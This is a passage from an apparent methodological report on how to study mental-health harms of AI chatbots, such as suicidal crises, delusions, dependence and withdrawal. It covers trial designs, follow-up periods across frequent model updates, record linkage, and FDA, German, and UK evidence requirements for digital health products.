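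Careless research also makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. If participants ignore the chatbot, or the questionnaire is poor at detecting psychosis, the two groups will look alike even if the new version is more harmful. In a trial meant to show a benefit, the same flaws make it harder for the company to get the result it wants. A non-inferiority result is convincing only if the trial could have detected harm, which it could demonstrate, for example, by detecting a difference between two versions already known to differ.

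### Holdback groups and staggered releases

The best design for a deployed chatbot is a randomised trial inside the product. The developer keeps a randomly chosen group of users, the *holdback group*, on the earlier version and gives everyone else the change. Any later difference in outcomes between the two groups is due to the change, provided that people stay on their assigned version and the developer measures outcomes for everyone.

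People often won't use only the version they were assigned. They may have a second account, use a competitor's chatbot, or get the new model through their employer. If 20% of the holdback group use the new version anyway and are affected by it like everyone else, the measured difference shrinks by 20%, and the first example needs about 46,000 people per group instead of 31,000. The old version also has to stay unchanged. If the developer keeps fixing its worst behaviour, which it may well feel obliged to do, the study gradually becomes a comparison of two new versions.

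Phang and colleagues show that OpenAI already has most of the tools needed to detect rare events. They ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, tied the results to internal user identifiers to follow people over time, and linked 4,076 survey responses to the same identifiers. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the classifiers' labels. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means nobody can check whether the classifier was right when a result is surprising. Another limitation is that the surveys appeared only on the website, while the voice mode under study was at first available only on phones.

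Companies routinely compare versions of their products without asking each user, which is hard to defend when the outcome being measured is suicide. For a change expected to affect serious harm, people should be able to agree or refuse before the developer assigns them a version. The results then describe only those who agreed, but the comparison between the groups remains fair.

Lawyers may object to a holdback group more strongly than users do. It leaves a record that the company knowingly kept some people on a version it thought was worse, and if one of them dies, the family's lawyers will ask for that record. A protocol approved by an outside ethics committee, with a written account of why the company was uncertain, offers some protection. A staggered release does too, and it needn't lengthen the average wait.

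The medical version of a staggered release is a *stepped-wedge trial*, in which groups switch to the new treatment one after another in random order until all of them have it. *A regional systems intervention for suicide prevention in the Netherlands (SUPREMOCOL)* describes a plan for such a trial in the province of Noord-Brabant, with suicide deaths as the main outcome. The province had 365 suicides in 2017, and the researchers aimed to detect a 20% fall. They expected to lose track of nobody, because Statistics Netherlands reports the province's suicides whether or not people stay in touch with the researchers.

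A staggered release gives a reliable comparison only if the order is random and the effect appears before the next group switches. Developers don't usually plan for either. They tend to start with paying customers or one country, whose users differ from the rest, and the delay between groups is often short. If the last group waits only a month, detecting the 20% fall in suicides takes about 30 million people per group, instead of the 2.5 million needed over a year, because each person is followed for a twelfth of the time. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but extra users can't reveal a harm that takes three months to develop. The analysis also has to compare groups in the same week, so that the season affects both equally.

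### Comparing groups that nobody randomised

Outsiders can't randomise a company's users, and companies often forget to. The usual fallback is *difference-in-differences*. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in the group that got the product and subtract the change in a group that didn't:

effect = (after − before, with the product) − (after − before, without it).

If the share of worrying posts rises from 2% to 4% among users of a chatbot and from 3% to 3.5% among other people, the estimated effect is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate relies on the *parallel trends* assumption that both would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot, and nobody can observe whether that is true.

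Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used the method to study users of Replika, a companion chatbot. They found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in Reddit's main Replika forum, and collected everything those people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared in a Replika forum. They did the same for three control groups, who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about neither. They drew the last group from forums on films and cute animals and assigned its members made-up start dates.

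The researchers then matched the groups by *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a person was a Replika user given their earlier posts, including how often those posts expressed depression or suicidal thoughts. They compared people with similar scores and dropped those without a counterpart, which left 1,984 Replika users. Automated classifiers estimated the share of each person's posts that expressed various kinds of distress. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more that share rose among Replika users than among each control group.

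| Posts expressing | Chatbot forums | Voice assistant forums | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |

All nine differences are statistically significant and in the same direction, so they probably don't just reflect Reddit users in general getting gloomier. But I don't think they show that Replika makes people suicidal, for several reasons.

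People often look for a companion chatbot because something has just gone wrong, such as a breakup or a death. If so, their posts would have become darker even without it. Matching on the previous year's posts can't correct for an event that happened last week. All three control groups share this weakness, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs, where a sudden decline just before the start date would be easy to miss. They acknowledge that the study can't establish causality.

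The start date is also doubtful, because it marks someone's first post in a Replika forum, not their first conversation with Replika. Some people may have used the chatbot happily for a year and joined the forum only when something upset them. Yuan and colleagues mention that many users were distressed when Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature. For anyone who joined to complain about that, the study would be measuring the effect of losing a companion.

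The paper doesn't describe excluding posts in the Replika forums from the outcome, and people naturally discuss feelings and loneliness more there than in a forum about films. Part of the rise could therefore come from where people were posting rather than how they felt. The size of the estimate also depends on the comparison group. The figure for suicidal thoughts is more than twice as high when the comparison group is chatbot users as when it is people who posted about neither kind of AI.

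In their Reddit study, Yuan and colleagues argue that randomising people to a companion chatbot would be neither practical nor ethical. Guingrich and Graziano ran such a trial with Replika and found no significant effect on loneliness after three weeks. Their participants hadn't sought out a companion chatbot, though, so both studies' results may be correct, but for different groups of people. The Reddit study is a good reason to run a randomised trial among people who are about to sign up for a companion chatbot.

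A developer could do much better with the same method, since it knows the exact date each person started using the chatbot. It could also use changes unrelated to users' states of mind, such as a safeguard that one country's law requires six months before the developer introduces it elsewhere. Researchers would compare the trend in that country with trends elsewhere, and repeat the analysis with false start dates to see whether it finds effects where there can't be any. The comparison fails if something else affects the trend in that country at the same time, and a new law about chatbots will often come with news coverage that changes how people use them.

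### Comparing people with themselves

Differences between users matter less if each person serves as their own control. In a *self-controlled case series*, a method from vaccine safety, researchers study only people who had the event and check whether it tended to happen during periods of exposure.

Take 300 people who went to hospital with psychosis in a given year. Suppose each had 30 days of very heavy chatbot use and 335 other days. If use made no difference, about 25 of the admissions should fall in the heavy periods. If 50 do, the rate during heavy use is

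(50/30) / (250/335) ≈ 2.2

times the rate at other times. Genes, childhood and long-standing diagnoses can't explain this, because they are the same on both kinds of day. The method is also economical, since 300 cases may be enough where a trial would need hundreds of thousands of people.

The method's weakness for chatbots is that the onset of an episode can itself increase use. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little and talks a lot, and a chatbot is available all night, so heavy use would come just before admission even if it did no harm. The method also assumes that the event doesn't affect later exposure. A psychiatric ward may take away a patient's phone, which distorts the count of unexposed days. After a suicide there are no later days to count, so the standard version of the method doesn't work for deaths.

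It may be more useful for comparing versions. If heavy use was associated with 2.2 times the admission rate under the old model and 1.3 times under the new one, the insomnia problem would probably have inflated both figures by a similar amount, so the drop would still be informative. That reasoning fails if the new model turns away people who seem manic. Their heavy use would disappear from the logs, and the ratio would fall even if just as many of them were hospitalized.

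### Linking users to health records

Researchers running a case series need to know who went to hospital, as do those running a trial that counts suicide attempts without relying on surveys. They have to link the developer's conversations to the health system's diagnoses, which assumes that names and dates of birth match correctly, doctors record the events consistently, and both groups are equally likely to seek care. Linking records can be fairly straightforward in countries with national health registers. In the US, researchers can check a national index of deaths, but hospital records are scattered among many systems.

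Few users will want a chatbot company to see their psychiatric history, with good reason. Someone could lose a job or custody of a child if a file combining their suicidal conversations with hospital diagnoses leaked. A randomised trial can avoid creating such a file. The company gives an independent body, such as a university or public health agency, a list of the participants and the version each was assigned. That body looks up admissions and deaths and publishes the totals for each version. The company does not have to share any conversations or receive any diagnoses. Non-randomised designs are more intrusive because they require data on when and how much each person used the chatbot.

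The developer should ask users for consent before assigning them to a version, and should do so in plain words rather than in the terms of service. Many people will refuse, especially those who believe that a company is spying on them, and they may be exactly the people a study of delusions needs. If only 2% of users agree, the developer would have to ask about 16 million people to get the 328,000 it needs to detect a 20% fall in suicides and attempts. To study deaths alone, it would have to ask 250 million. Asking 16 million is realistic for the largest chatbots, but asking 250 million barely is, so suicide attempts and psychiatric admissions are better main outcomes than deaths. Refusals don't bias the comparison between versions, but the result may not hold for the people who refused.

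The company's own reluctance may be harder to overcome than its users'. A linked study could find that an update increased suicide attempts, and plaintiffs could use that finding in court, which gives the company an incentive not to run one. Varenicline's manufacturer faced a similar risk with EAGLES, but the FDA had required the trial. A developer that volunteers can reassure outsiders by registering the analysis in advance and letting the independent body publish the result whatever it is.

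## How long to follow users when models change every few weeks

Even a study linked to hospital records will miss a harm that takes longer to develop than the study lasts. Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on friendships for three months, and then each month 1% of the users not yet affected lose touch with most of their friends. A four-week study would find no effect, but after a year about 9% of users would be affected.

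### How fast each harm develops

There is little direct evidence on timing, so the periods below rest on a few cases and on reasoning about how each harm arises.

| Harm | Time it may take to develop | When to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Worsened suicidal crisis | Hours to days | Within three days of the conversation, then after a week and a month |
| Delusions or mania | Weeks to months | Every month for six months |
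| Emotional dependence | Months | After one, three and six months |
| Social withdrawal | A year or more | Every three months for at least a year |

Someone close to a suicide attempt may act within hours of a conversation, or the crisis may pass. A survey at the end of the month would come too late to show whether a particular reply made things worse. But a claim that a product reduces suicidal thoughts in general needs a longer study. In the LifeBuoy trial, the therapy app's advantage over the sham appeared only at 60 days.

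Delusions can take longer to build up. The 13-year-old girl in the London case exchanged messages with a chatbot for about three months. An eight-week study that began with her first message would probably have ended before her parents took her to hospital.

Attachment can start within weeks. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already used AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their views of it had begun to converge with their views of their own companions. People who have never had an AI companion may take longer, because participants' opinions of their own companions strongly predicted their opinions of the new chatbot. Seeing a chatbot as a companion also differs from depending on it, and signs of dependence, such as neglected work or repeated failures to cut down, take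 months to appear.

Social withdrawal is probably the slowest harm to appear, because most friendships survive a few missed weekends. Following people for a full year also lets researchers compare each person's social life at the same time of year.

### How long studies have lasted

Most trials are much shorter than this. The OpenAI and MIT trial and the Kirk trial each lasted four weeks, the Replika trial three, and the Therabot and juli trials eight. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 29 trials in which people used a therapy chatbot for one to 16 weeks. Only 11 trials measured anything after that, and only one did so as late as six months. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) summarises 14 earlier reviews.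 One of these covered 32 studies, which most commonly lasted two to four weeks, and five of them lasted a day or less.

FDA advisers have asked for longer trials without saying how long. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the committee wanted independent investigators to test AI therapy devices "over a substantial duration of time" and wanted manufacturers to keep following trends after release.

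#### Whether the benefits last

Suhas and colleagues write that improvements from chatbots "do not persist" and disappear by three months. They cite a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, which found improvements of 0.26 standard deviations in depression and 0.19 in anxiety, with the largest benefits at about eight weeks. The meta-analysis reports only that it detected no substantial effects at three months. The benefits may have disappeared by then, or they may have gone undetected because the trials followed too few people for that long.

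The newer review by Gong and colleagues helps show how uncertain this is. The table gives improvements over the control groups in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

| | End of treatment | Up to three months later | Three months later or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.36 (−0.06 to 0.77) | 0.28 (−0.17 to 0.74) |
| Anxiety | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) | 0.06 (−0.09 to 0.21) | 0.32 (−0.21 to 0.84) |

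The figures for three months or more come from four trials each. Their intervals include both no benefit and a larger benefit than at the end of treatment, and the estimate for anxiety is higher than it was at the end. The columns also cover different sets of trials, so the apparent decline in depression benefits may partly reflect which trials followed up with participants. Nobody has shown whether the benefits last or fade.

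These results may not apply to today's chatbots. Six of the nine trials with follow-up data on depression tested chatbots that followed scripts. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* concludes that there is still no robust evidence of any benefit from chatbots based on large language models.

If a developer argues that its chatbot's benefits outweigh the remaining harm, it matters how long the benefits last. If relief from depression peaks at eight weeks and social withdrawal takes a year to develop, an eight-week study will measure nearly all of the benefit and almost none of the harm.

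### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI, a platform where people talk to fictional characters, romantic partners and other invented personas. Of these, 439 completed a second survey an average of 362.5 days later.

The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much personal information they shared with them. They also asked about well-being, including life satisfaction, mood, loneliness and support from others. The second survey added a question about time spent with other people in person.

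None of the three measures at the start (intensity of use, companionship use and self-disclosure) directly predicted well-being a year later, once the researchers had adjusted for earlier well-being and for use at that later point. But they did find an indirect link. People who used the chatbots more intensively or more for companionship at the start tended to still do so a year later, and those who used them more for companionship at that point had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links for companionship gives −0.02, so one standard deviation more companionship use at the start went with well-being 0.02 standard deviations lower a year later. The figures were −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for self-disclosure. All three are statistically significant, two of them only narrowly.

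Heavier users spent less time with others in person, which seemed to account for most of the link between current use and lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but the estimated effect is again only about 0.02 standard deviations.

#### Correcting for dropout

The study lost 63% of its participants. Most couldn't be reached because they had stopped using Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. That is less worrying than if they had quit in distress, but people who used chatbots more intensively or had higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use and 27% lower for each standard deviation of higher well-being.

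Zhang and colleagues used a *Heckman correction*, which tries to adjust for unmeasured differences between people who return and people who don't. They first estimated how likely each person was to return, and then calculated

λ = φ(*z*) / Φ(*z*),

where *z* is the person's score for returning, φ(*z*) is the height of a standard bell curve at that score, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve below it. λ is largest for people who came back against the odds. Suppose people who are unhappy for reasons that the first survey missed are especially keen to return. Then those who return against the odds will tend to be unhappier than their other answers predict, and including λ in the analysis can remove the resulting bias.

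The correction can therefore work even when data are missing not at random, but it relies on strong assumptions. In practice, it needs a variable that affects whether people return without affecting their well-being. The strongest predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had completed on Prolific. Someone who does hundreds of online surveys may also see less of their friends, in which case the correction could introduce bias.

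#### Why the study can't establish cause

Although the study lasted a year, its main links are between things people reported in the same survey. Chatbot use may have reduced time with friends and made people unhappy, or unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to a chatbot. A breakup or the loss of a job could also have caused all three. The study's two surveys can't separate these explanations, especially as the first didn't ask about time with other people.

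The study also lacked a group of people who didn't use Character.AI. The researchers couldn't see how the company changed its models or moderation during the study, so they can't link the results to any particular version.

### Trials that outlast the model

Developers have good reason to object that the results of a year-long trial will describe a retired model. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). If Google kept replacing the app's model every seven weeks, a year-long trial that began with Argon would end about seven models later.

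Unlike a drug, a chatbot can change during a trial. If a year-long trial of Argon found harm, Google could reasonably answer that its current model behaves differently, and critics could say the same if the trial found no harm. Keeping participants on Argon for the whole year wouldn't help, because the trial would be testing a product that nobody else was using, and participants would miss any safety improvements.

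The objection is weaker for harms that develop quickly. Seven weeks is long enough to study suicidal crises and to catch some delusional episodes. Dependence and withdrawal take longer to develop, but users keep using the product after its model changes. Someone who becomes isolated over a year may have talked to seven models, and blaming only the last would make little sense. For slow harms, researchers should study the product as people use it, including the updates.

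### Testing what stays the same

Some parts of a chatbot remain when the model changes, such as its memory, its voice mode or a rule against claiming to miss the user. A developer could randomly assign people to have memory on or off for a year and give both groups every new model on the same day. The difference between the groups would be the effect of memory, averaged over the year's models.

The average may not apply to the next model. Memory might be fairly harmless in a chatbot that questions delusions but much more dangerous in one that agrees with them. Comparing the groups separately for each model would help detect such differences, but each comparison would be less precise, and effects from earlier models would carry over into later comparisons.

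A new model can also change in ways that no feature switch controls, such as how warm it is or how readily it disagrees. *Rolling cohorts* can track the combined effect. Every month, the developer enrols a new group of users and a randomly chosen control group, and follows both for a year. In December it would have one-year results for people who joined the previous December, six-month results for those who joined in June, and one-month results for those who joined in November.

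The one-month results would describe recent models, while the one-year results would show harms that develop slowly. If the effects on attachment after a month reliably predicted the effects on isolation after a year, researchers could learn something about a new model's long-term risks from one month of data. But getting one-year results for even a dozen groups would take about two years, and after a major change to the product, the one-month effects might no longer predict the one-year effects.

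### Bridging studies

A *bridging study* is a short study that checks whether an existing result still applies after a change. Before a major update, the developer could randomly assign people to the old or new version for four weeks and compare the two groups' mood, attachment to the chatbot, time spent with it and signs of delusions. If every difference stayed within a margin set in advance, that would support applying the earlier long-term result to the new version.

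Small increases in harm can add up across updates. Suppose a new version passes if the share of users who deteriorate is no more than 0.5 percentage points higher than with the previous version. After seven updates, the share could be 3.5 points higher even though every version passed. To prevent this, the developer also has to compare each new version with the one tested in the long trial, which means keeping that version available to a small test group.

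Memory makes bridging studies harder to design. Two people using the same model on the same day may get very different replies if the chatbot has a year of notes about one of them. If those notes record that the user has been chosen for a secret mission, the new model may treat this as fact. A study that recruits only new users, or clears everyone's memory at the start, would miss this problem, so researchers need to include long-standing users with their histories intact.

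Studies also need to include people who have long conversations. Suhas and colleagues cite a medical safety test of 27 models in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over conversations designed to provoke failures. Participants who chat for five minutes a day may never reach the point where a model starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues add that a run of reliable answers can build users' trust and make them less likely to notice when the chatbot gets worse.

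### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical devices that use AI have a similar problem, because significant changes normally require a new submission to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) describes a way to avoid this. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

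The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each with criteria for success that the manufacturer sets beforehand. Testing should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one, which guards against the gradual worsening in the example above. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not release the change. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission, but significant changes outside it probably do. A plan can't change what the device is for.

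When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025, the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, according to its *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). The summary adds that AI mental health products may rely on general-purpose models that are "intended to change rapidly over time". Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* reports that the agency was exploring change control plans for adaptive models.

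These plans suit small updates better than new models. A developer can say in advance that it will retrain its classifier for suicidal thoughts, and how accurate the new version must be. It can't list everything that will differ in its next model, because training changes many behaviours at once. But it can commit in advance to stopping a release if it sees certain results, such as a rise in users' attachment to the chatbot above a stated limit, whatever the cause.

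### When a result carries over

Suppose a year-long trial finds that a chatbot doesn't increase social withdrawal. The developer then releases an update that improves the chatbot's coding and corrects some outdated crisis line numbers, but doesn't change its memory, manner or audience. In a four-week bridging study that includes long-standing users, time spent with the chatbot and attachment to it are no higher for the new version than for the previous version or the one in the trial. The developer can then reasonably apply the trial's result to the update.

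The next update lets the chatbot remember all past conversations and bring them up unprompted. The chatbot may do better on response tests because it can recognise a user who mentioned suicide last month. But it may also feel much more like a friend, and a four-week study can't show how that affects someone's social life over a year. The developer needs a new long-term study before it can repeat its claim about withdrawal. It would also need one before applying the result to a romantic persona, or to teenagers if the trial had enrolled only adults.

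The developer doesn't have to repeat every study after each change. For instance, a new memory feature doesn't invalidate evidence about how the chatbot responds to a first-time user in a suicidal crisis, because the chatbot has no earlier conversations with that user to remember. A new underlying model might invalidate that evidence, so the developer should repeat the short crisis studies even if it can keep the year-long result.

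If the year-long trial had found that the chatbot increased withdrawal, retiring the model wouldn't show that the problem was gone. The developer would need evidence that the new version had removed the cause, especially if it kept the memory, voice and personality that users had become attached to.

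## What regulators and consumer law require

A developer that released that memory update without running any of these studies would usually break no medical law. Medical regulators demand evidence for products that companies offer as treatments or diagnostic tools, and companies mostly don't offer general-purpose chatbots as either. Consumer law covers more, because it applies to what a company says about almost any product.

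### Intended use

The FDA's authority over an app depends on its *intended use*, the purpose for which the company offers it. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a disease. The same language model can therefore be a device in one app and not in another. A company normally needs the FDA's permission and a clinical trial to sell the model as a therapist for people with major depression, but needs neither to sell it as a general-purpose assistant, even if far more depressed people talk to the assistant.

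A disclaimer doesn't settle the question, because the FDA also considers a product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. One could argue that a developer intends its chatbot for people with mental illness if it knows many users want help with their mental health and has worked with clinicians to train the model to respond to psychosis. But if safety training counted as evidence of medical intent, developers would have a reason to do less of it. The FDA has so far concentrated on products with a stated medical purpose. At its advisers' November 2025 meeting on generative AI for mental health, the chair said the meeting would not focus on broadly available tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

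The word "mitigation" in the legal definition of a device refers to a disease that the user has. Altman claimed to have mitigated harms linked to ChatGPT itself, and that claim doesn't make ChatGPT a treatment. Oddly, this means a company has to give the FDA clinical evidence before marketing its chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not before saying that the chatbot no longer makes depression worse.

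Some mental health apps also fall outside device law. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease isn't a device, according to Covington's *FDA issues revised guidance on general wellness products* (2026). The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, sets out the agency's policy on low-risk wellness products. These products may claim to promote relaxation or help manage stress, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). An app marketed for managing stress may therefore need no clinical evidence, while one marketed for treating generalised anxiety disorder does, even if the two hold identical conversations.

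Products between these groups are legally devices but pose so little risk that the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules, which is called *enforcement discretion*. One example is an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

At the November meeting, a psychologist from Slingshot AI argued that well-designed wellness chatbots, such as the company's Ash, can remain low-risk under the existing policy. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research called the distinction between wellness tools and mental health devices flawed, because vulnerable users may move quickly from mild problems to crises. Slingshot's own audit of Ash supports her point, as it found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 1% of sampled conversations.

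### How the FDA authorises a device

A company that does make a medical claim usually takes one of three routes:

- *premarket approval*, for high-risk devices, where the company must independently demonstrate safety and effectiveness;
- *De Novo classification*, for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk;
- *510(k) clearance*, for devices with low to moderate risk that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

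By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, most of them available only on prescription. Companies typically run randomised trials with a closely matched sham or active control to rule out a placebo effect. The FDA sets no standard length for these trials, which depends on the course of the disorder, how long treatment lasts and what the company wants to claim.

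#### Rejoyn

Rejoyn, a six-week prescription app from the drug company Otsuka, shows what these expectations mean in practice. It is for adults with major depression who already take an antidepressant. It combines a memory exercise using emotional faces with short therapy lessons and text messages, and has no chatbot. The FDA cleared it in March 2024 through the 510(k) route, as equivalent to reSET, an app for substance use disorder. Although the two treat different conditions, the FDA classes both as computerised behavioural therapy and requires clinical data showing that each device in that class delivers a validated form of therapy.

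Otsuka's summary of the evidence, published by the FDA (2024), describes a trial that randomly assigned 386 people to Rejoyn or a sham app. The sham, a memory exercise with shapes, took as much time and attention as Rejoyn but left out its emotional faces and lessons. The main endpoint was the six-week change in depression on the Montgomery-Åsberg scale, which clinicians score from 0 to 60.

| Analysis | Rejoyn | Sham | Difference (95% interval) | *p* |
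|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis: 354 people who used their app and had a follow-up score | −9.03 | −7.25 | −1.78 (−3.60 to 0.05) | 0.057 |
| Everyone randomised | −8.78 | −6.66 | −2.12 (−3.93 to −0.32) | 0.021 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the app had no effect. Otsuka had set a threshold of 0.049 for the main analysis, and the trial narrowly missed it. The benefit was significant in the analysis of everyone randomised, and there are good reasons to prefer that analysis because it keeps the randomly assigned groups intact. But Otsuka hadn't chosen it as the main test beforehand.

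By week 10, the difference between the Rejoyn and sham groups had shrunk to 1.03 points, which was not clinically significant according to Otsuka's summary. The sham group had improved by almost 10 points by then, so a study without a control group would have made Rejoyn look about ten times as effective as it was.

The trial provides little evidence about rare harms. During treatment, 6 of 187 people using Rejoyn and 9 of 186 using the sham reported clinically important suicidality. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5.6 percentage points lower with Rejoyn to 2.4 points higher. The investigators attributed none of the adverse events to the app, which is reassuring but relies on their judgment of each case.

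Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen told the FDA's advisers that the agency had cleared digital devices on limited evidence. Rejoyn's results make that complaint understandable. FDA clearance doesn't guarantee a large or lasting benefit. Even so, Otsuka had to test Rejoyn against a carefully matched sham, set an endpoint in advance and ask about adverse events. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have to do any of these things.

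#### Generative AI products

The FDA asked its advisers about a hypothetical prescription chatbot that treats major depression in adults who aren't in therapy. According to the FDA's minutes, the committee wanted trials that used stronger comparators than waiting lists and excluded as few groups as possible. It also wanted endpoints beyond the PHQ-9, including how well patients function and how often the chatbot misses a safety problem. Testing would start under clinicians' supervision and move in steps towards independent use. After release, the manufacturer would monitor for declining performance and overuse, and patients and clinicians would have a clear way to report harm.

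The committee saw much more risk in selling such a chatbot without a prescription, and the most risk in one that diagnoses and treats several conditions on its own. For children and adolescents, it wanted large paediatric trials and continuous oversight by clinicians. People use a general-purpose chatbot much as they would use the riskiest of these hypothetical products. Anyone can open it without being assessed by a clinician and bring any problem to it. But the committee's advice doesn't apply to it, because its developer hasn't said that it treats anything.

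By late September 2026 the FDA hadn't authorised a generative AI product for a mental health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app company, counts 1,614 authorised AI devices and none of this kind. The FDA did clear Motivista, a prescription app that isn't conversational AI, for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as reduced motivation. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) describes the app as an addition to care managed by a clinician.

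One generative product, an AI therapy service called Unpacked, can reach patients without premarket authorisation from the FDA. Manufacturers can request enforcement discretion under a pilot that covers conditions including depression and anxiety, according to the FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot*. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA picked Unpacked's maker, the London company Limbic, which will collect real-world data while exempt. Its selection therefore isn't evidence that the service works. A clinician remains responsible for each patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*.

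The rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would suit products that change often, but rare harms would be discovered only in patients after release, and only if the monitoring could detect them. Companies might also submit a file about an underlying model, though this wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

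The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and sets no expectations about evidence. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

### Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany has a separate list of digital health applications (*DiGA* in German) that doctors can prescribe and public health insurers must pay for. To get on it, an app must already be a certified medical device. Its manufacturer must also show a "positive healthcare effect", which means either a medical benefit, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in how patients manage their care. The evidence must come from a quantitative study comparing people who use the app with people who receive ordinary treatment, no treatment or a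 similar listed app. The comparison must reflect German healthcare in practice, so a waiting list can qualify where patients often wait for therapy. Higher-risk apps need a prospective study that shows a medical benefit.

A manufacturer without such a study can apply for a *provisional listing* by submitting initial data that make a benefit plausible and an evaluation plan from an independent scientific institution. It then has 12 months to complete the study, and the regulator can extend the deadline by up to 12 more. Insurers pay for the app in the meantime, and their national association has repeatedly objected to this. The arrangement at least makes public which apps have demonstrated a benefit and which still have to, whereas a developer's announcement that it has mitigated a harm has no label making that distinction.

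In the UK, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what is worth buying. Its evidence standards framework, updated in 2022, sorts digital products into three tiers. Tier A covers products that save staff time or money without directly affecting patients' health. Tier B covers products that help people communicate about their health or manage it themselves. Tier C covers products that diagnose or treat conditions or guide clinical decisions. A tier C treatment needs a high-quality study of its effectiveness, with a comparator that reflects current UK care. The framework is for buyers, so a chatbot that the public downloads directly doesn't have to meet it.

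The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides what counts as a medical device. Under its February 2025 guidance, a digital mental health product counts if it has a medical purpose and enough functionality, which a plain mood diary or a page of advice wouldn't have. In 2023 the MHRA wrote that general-purpose language models are unlikely to be devices if their developers make no medical claims, but that models adapted for medical purposes probably are. Even a product that counts as a device may face little outside checking, because British rules have put much medical software in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products.

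| | FDA | DiGA | NICE, tier C treatments | MHRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Well-controlled prospective trial, typically randomised | Quantitative comparative study | High-quality study of effectiveness | Clinical evaluation that fits the device's purpose and risk |
| Comparator | Sham or active control | Usual treatment, no treatment or a similar listed app | Current care in the UK | None fixed |
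| Endpoint | Clinically meaningful change, chosen in advance | Medical benefit or better-organised care | Outcomes that matter for the condition | Safety and performance for the stated purpose |
| Duration | Depends on the disorder and treatment | No fixed length, but a deadline of 12 to 24 months for provisional listings | None fixed | None fixed |
| After release | Report serious harms and malfunctions | Report significant changes and, under a 2024 law, continuing data on use and patients' health | Track use and performance under an agreed plan | Monitor the device and report serious incidents |

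The FDA can also order studies after release, as it did with EAGLES. The FDA's database lists no predetermined change control plan for Rejoyn.

These schemes mainly test whether a product helps people more than a comparator does, and weigh harm against that benefit, so none tests exactly what a mitigation claim asserts. A developer could meet the German standard by showing that its chatbot helps people more than being on a waiting list does, even if the chatbot harms more people than its previous version did. The schemes are more useful as a guide to the kind of evidence that counts. Three of the four call for a comparison group for a treatment, and a chatbot's scores on invented conversations would not count under any of them as proof that it improves patients' health.

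### Evidence for advertising claims

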